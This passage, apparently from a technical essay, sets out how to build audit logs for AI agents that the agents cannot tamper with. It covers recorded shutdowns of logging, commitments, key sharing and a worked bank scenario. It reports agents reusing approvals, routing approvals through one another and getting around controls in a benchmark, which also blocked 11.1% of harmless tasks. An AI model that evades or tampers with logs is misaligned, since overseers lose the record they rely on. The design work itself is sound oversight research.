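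These rules mainly restrict people, but an agent may have an administrator's powers. Surapani and colleagues report that NIST's cybersecurity centre has identified audit trail integrity as a gap for agents and wants logs that resist tampering by the agents.

It is also unclear who should apply such rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build the logging and deployers to configure it, including its tamper protection. This division suits everyday operation, but the deployer is often the party being audited, so someone else should approve any settings that weaken the log.

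### An off switch that records its own use

If one person can stop the log, the system can at least record that they did. WithPCI's *Audit logs capture all initialization, stopping, or pausing of the audit logs* reproduces a rule from the payment card industry's security standard. The rule requires logs to record every start, stop and pause, because malicious users often turn logging off before doing something illicit.

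A record of the log being switched off has to be kept somewhere the switch can't affect. On AWS, the command that stops a trail should appear in the 90-day record that customers can't disable. *AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended*, from detection.fyi, provides an alert rule for this command and advises investigators to find out who gave it, when logging resumed, and what sensitive activity took place around that time.

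An alert may still come too late to prevent harm. AWS typically delivers events within five minutes. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 35 in that time.

A counter that keeps running while the log is off makes the gap easier to measure. If the last entry before a pause is number 5,120 and the first one afterwards is 5,161, the agent took 40 unrecorded actions. This works only if the principal can't reset the counter or have the agent act without advancing it.

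### A minimum record with optional content

The principal could also be allowed to switch off only part of the log. Google Cloud and AWS already keep a core record that customers can't disable, while the rest of the log is optional. Their core records omit most reads of customer data, but an agent's minimum record should cover every consequential action, including reading confidential data. Each entry should include the time, the agent, the person it acted for, the type of action and any approval. The principal could decide whether to also keep the prompts, documents and messages.

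Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a system that decides separately for each field how much to log. It records some fields in full, such as the number of attachments. It simplifies more revealing ones, so that an email address becomes a domain and a payee becomes a yes or no answer to whether they are on an approved list. It leaves out fields that no policy needs, such as an email's subject. Of the 19 fields in Oswal's reference set, the system logs 11 in full, six in simplified form and two not at all.

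The system also leaves out any field that nobody has classified. This protects privacy if a developer forgets to classify one, but it could give an auditor nearly empty entries for a new tool.

Customers can also limit what their agents disclose to the log, and later settings can tighten but not loosen that limit. An audit trail similarly needs a minimum, a list of required fields that the principal can extend but not shorten.

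### A pause that needs a second signature

A principal sometimes has a good reason to stop recording content, for example while an agent searches privileged legal documents. The principal could request a pause from someone with a different interest, such as a client's representative or a compliance officer. The pause should end automatically. If the rules allow two 30-minute pauses a week, the principal can hide at most one hour of content a week.

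Qishuai Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* studied approvals for agents' actions. In an earlier version of the system, an agent could reuse an old approval, and the system blocked only 77.8% of the attempts in the relevant tests. It blocked all of them after each approval was limited to a single use. An approval to pause the log should likewise work only once, and it should specify the agent and when the pause starts and ends. An unanswered request should count as a refusal, as it does in Jing's system.

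The approver of a pause in logging should be a person whom the requester can't instruct. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can undermine separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. If an employee configures both the agent that requests a pause and the agent that approves it, the employee has in effect approved their own request.

The minimum record should normally continue during a pause. In the rare cases where even the type of action would reveal a secret, the log could record only the number of actions.

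### Hiding the content while proving the action

A log can prove that an action took place without showing its details. For each entry, the harness chooses a random number r and computes:

```
commitment = H(r, content)
```

The harness encrypts r and the content, and puts the commitment in the part of the log that auditors can read. In a dispute, someone with the key reveals r and the content, and the auditor recomputes the hash. Nobody can feasibly find different content that gives the same hash.

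The random number prevents outsiders from recovering erased data by guessing, which can work against a plain hash. Without it, an outsider who knew that a payment went to one of 200 payees and was a whole number of euros up to 100,000 would have only 20 million combinations to try.

The harness should compute the commitment before it redacts the entry. Otherwise the commitment covers only the redacted version, and an auditor can't check what was removed. Oswal's system hashes the full details first, so an administrator can later change which fields the log shows without affecting the old hashes. But its formula doesn't include a random number, so someone could still guess a short, predictable action and check the guess against the hash.

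The software on the agent's side computes this hash and could misreport the details. Oswal suggests a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the simplified fields match the hashed details without revealing those details. The proof would not detect false details if the simplified fields matched them. To detect those, the auditor needs a hash from the service that received the action, like the one in a Sello receipt.

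Redactable signatures let someone remove parts of a record after it has been signed, while an auditor can still check the signature on the rest. A bank could use them to show a regulator a payment without the client's name. The signer must have seen the full record first, so this method limits who reads a record, but not what goes into it.

Destroying the key to encrypted content has the same effect as deleting the content, but the commitment and the minimum record remain. With a separate key for each client, a bank could erase one client's details and leave everyone else's readable. The bank should record in the log each time it destroys a key.

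Dividing an encryption key between two parties can make the log's content easier to destroy. If each holds half, neither can read the content alone, but either can make it unreadable by discarding their half. A better method gives three parties one share each and lets any two shares recover the key. No party can then read the content or destroy the key alone. Someone also has to keep a second copy of the encrypted content, since a custodian could otherwise delete that instead.

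### What the metadata still reveals

Times, recipients and types of action can reveal a secret even when the content is hidden. Oswal notes that an email domain reveals little if it belongs to a large public provider, but a small firm's domain can nearly identify the organisation that received the email, though not the person. The address of a specialist medical service can reveal what kind of condition a patient has, and a folder name can show that a file is a patient record.

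Removing only the identifying part of a field can also fail. An early version of Oswal's system looked for identifiers in file paths but left "patient-record-778812" intact, because the number was part of a longer name. A test that searched the whole output for the original value caught the mistake. The system now drops the last part of every path, so a policy can no longer distinguish between files in the same folder.

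Sello's receipts have an unencrypted header that shows which service signed them and the hash of the agent's token. Anyone reading the public log could see that the same unknown agent had called a clinic, a pharmacy and a debt adviser. The owner could prevent this by using a new token for each service, but would then have to keep every token to find the receipts.

Even the number of entries can be sensitive. If a bank's agents read one company's file 40 times in an evening, an observer might guess that a takeover is coming. The bank can hide such bursts of activity by publishing one commitment for all its clients at fixed intervals, and by adding dummy entries if it also publishes the number of entries.

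### The measured costs of separating duties

Jing built a system in which one part plans an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. The agent can't change the log or the rules. In a benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3% of attempts to get around the rules succeeded with no controls, compared with 7.7% with all of them. Without the operating system's sandbox, which restricts where programs can write, 30.8% succeeded.

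The full system also blocked six of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. Jing traces these refusals to rules that allowed writing to folders where the sandbox did not. The refusals therefore came from restricting the agent's actions, and a firm that only separates control of the log may avoid them.

The costs of the log itself were mostly about speed and reliability:

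| Measurement | First version | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost with two programs writing at once | 9.66% | 0% |
| Entries lost with eight programs writing at once | 31.32% | 0% |
| Finding the newest entry among 50,000 | 164 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Finding the oldest entry among 50,000 | 676 ms | 228 ms |

To stop the losses, Jing made the programs write one at a time and forced each entry to disk, which made writing an entry take about 4.5 times as long. The delay is worth accepting in an audit trail, because an auditor has little chance of noticing a deliberate omission in a log that loses nearly a third of its entries by accident. The reading software also skipped damaged entries without warning, so a separate check has to count them.

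Jing estimates that a system that makes a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 entries within a month or two. All these tests ran on one Windows computer, and they didn't measure how long people take to approve requests, which may well be the biggest drawback of a two-person rule.

### A bank, its regulator and a client

Suppose a bank employee uses an agent to manage a client's affairs. On 4 March the agent reads the client's file four times, emails a tax form to her accountant and pays a builder. The client wants as few people as possible to see her finances. She, the bank and the regulator all want to be able to tell if part of the agent's log is missing.

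The bank could divide control like this:

1. The harness writes a minimum record of each action and waits for the log server to confirm it before acting.
2. The harness encrypts the details with a key for this client. The bank's compliance department, the regulator and the client each hold one of three shares, and any two can recover the key.
3. The database, mail gateway and payment system keep their own logs, and the employee's department controls none of them. Every night, the compliance department compares these with the agent's log.
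4. Every ten minutes, the log server sends a commitment to an operator that the regulator appoints. It also sends a copy of the encrypted log, which the operator can't read.
5. The client gets an encrypted, numbered receipt for each action on her file.
6. The employee can ask the compliance department to pause the recording of details for up to 30 minutes. The minimum record, receipts and commitments continue.

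The four reads get receipts 211 to 214, the email gets 215 and the payment 216. Suppose the email went to the wrong accountant, and the employee persuades an administrator to delete the email's entry that evening. The compliance department finds the email in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. The regulator finds that the bank's log no longer matches the earlier commitment. The client has receipt 215, or a gap between 214 and 216 if the bank never sent it.

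An email that the harness never logged is harder to detect. The payment would then get number 215, so the client would see no gap, and the regulator's commitments would match. The compliance department would still find the email in the gateway's log. The gateway should issue the client's receipts for emails itself and send its own commitments to the regulator's operator, so that the client and the regulator can detect the email too.

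This arrangement keeps the content fairly private. The operator sees when the log server sends data and how much, but none of the details. The regulator can read the details only with the bank's or the client's share. The employee still sees the client's file because the work requires it.

### Collusion and actions without an outside witness

The arrangement protects some actions much better than others:

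| Action | Record outside the employee's control | Record outside the bank's control |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the builder | The payment system's log | The records of the builder's bank |
| Emailing the accountant | The mail gateway's log | The accountant's mail server |
| Reading the client's file | The database's log | None |
| Ignoring a fraud warning | Perhaps the log of the system that sent it | None |

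If the bank's managers have both the harness and the database omit a read from their logs, neither the regulator nor the client can detect it. The bank could create an outside record by encrypting the client's file and giving the key to an independent service that logs each time it releases the key. But that service would learn when the bank opens the file, and its outages would interrupt the bank's work. The bank could also keep a decrypted copy after the first release and reread it without requesting the key again.

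Collusion becomes riskier as more people have to take part. If each person independently has a 90% chance of keeping the secret, there is an 81% chance that two people will both keep it and a 53% chance that six all will. But people who answer to the same director aren't independent, and one order may be enough to silence them all.

The client may also be an accomplice. If she and the employee are laundering money, she won't report a missing receipt. If the compliance department joins them, they can destroy two of the three key shares, and the regulator can't decrypt the log with the one that remains. The regulator could prevent this by holding a complete key, but it could then read every client's details without asking anyone. A compromise is to give the third share to a court-supervised trustee and let the regulator decrypt only the payment details on its own, since those matter most for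 money laundering.

However control of the bank's logs is divided, they don't cover what happens outside its systems. The employee could photograph the client's file and have an agent on a personal phone analyse it. The database would show that the employee opened the file, which the job requires, but the bank would have no record of what the second agent did with it.
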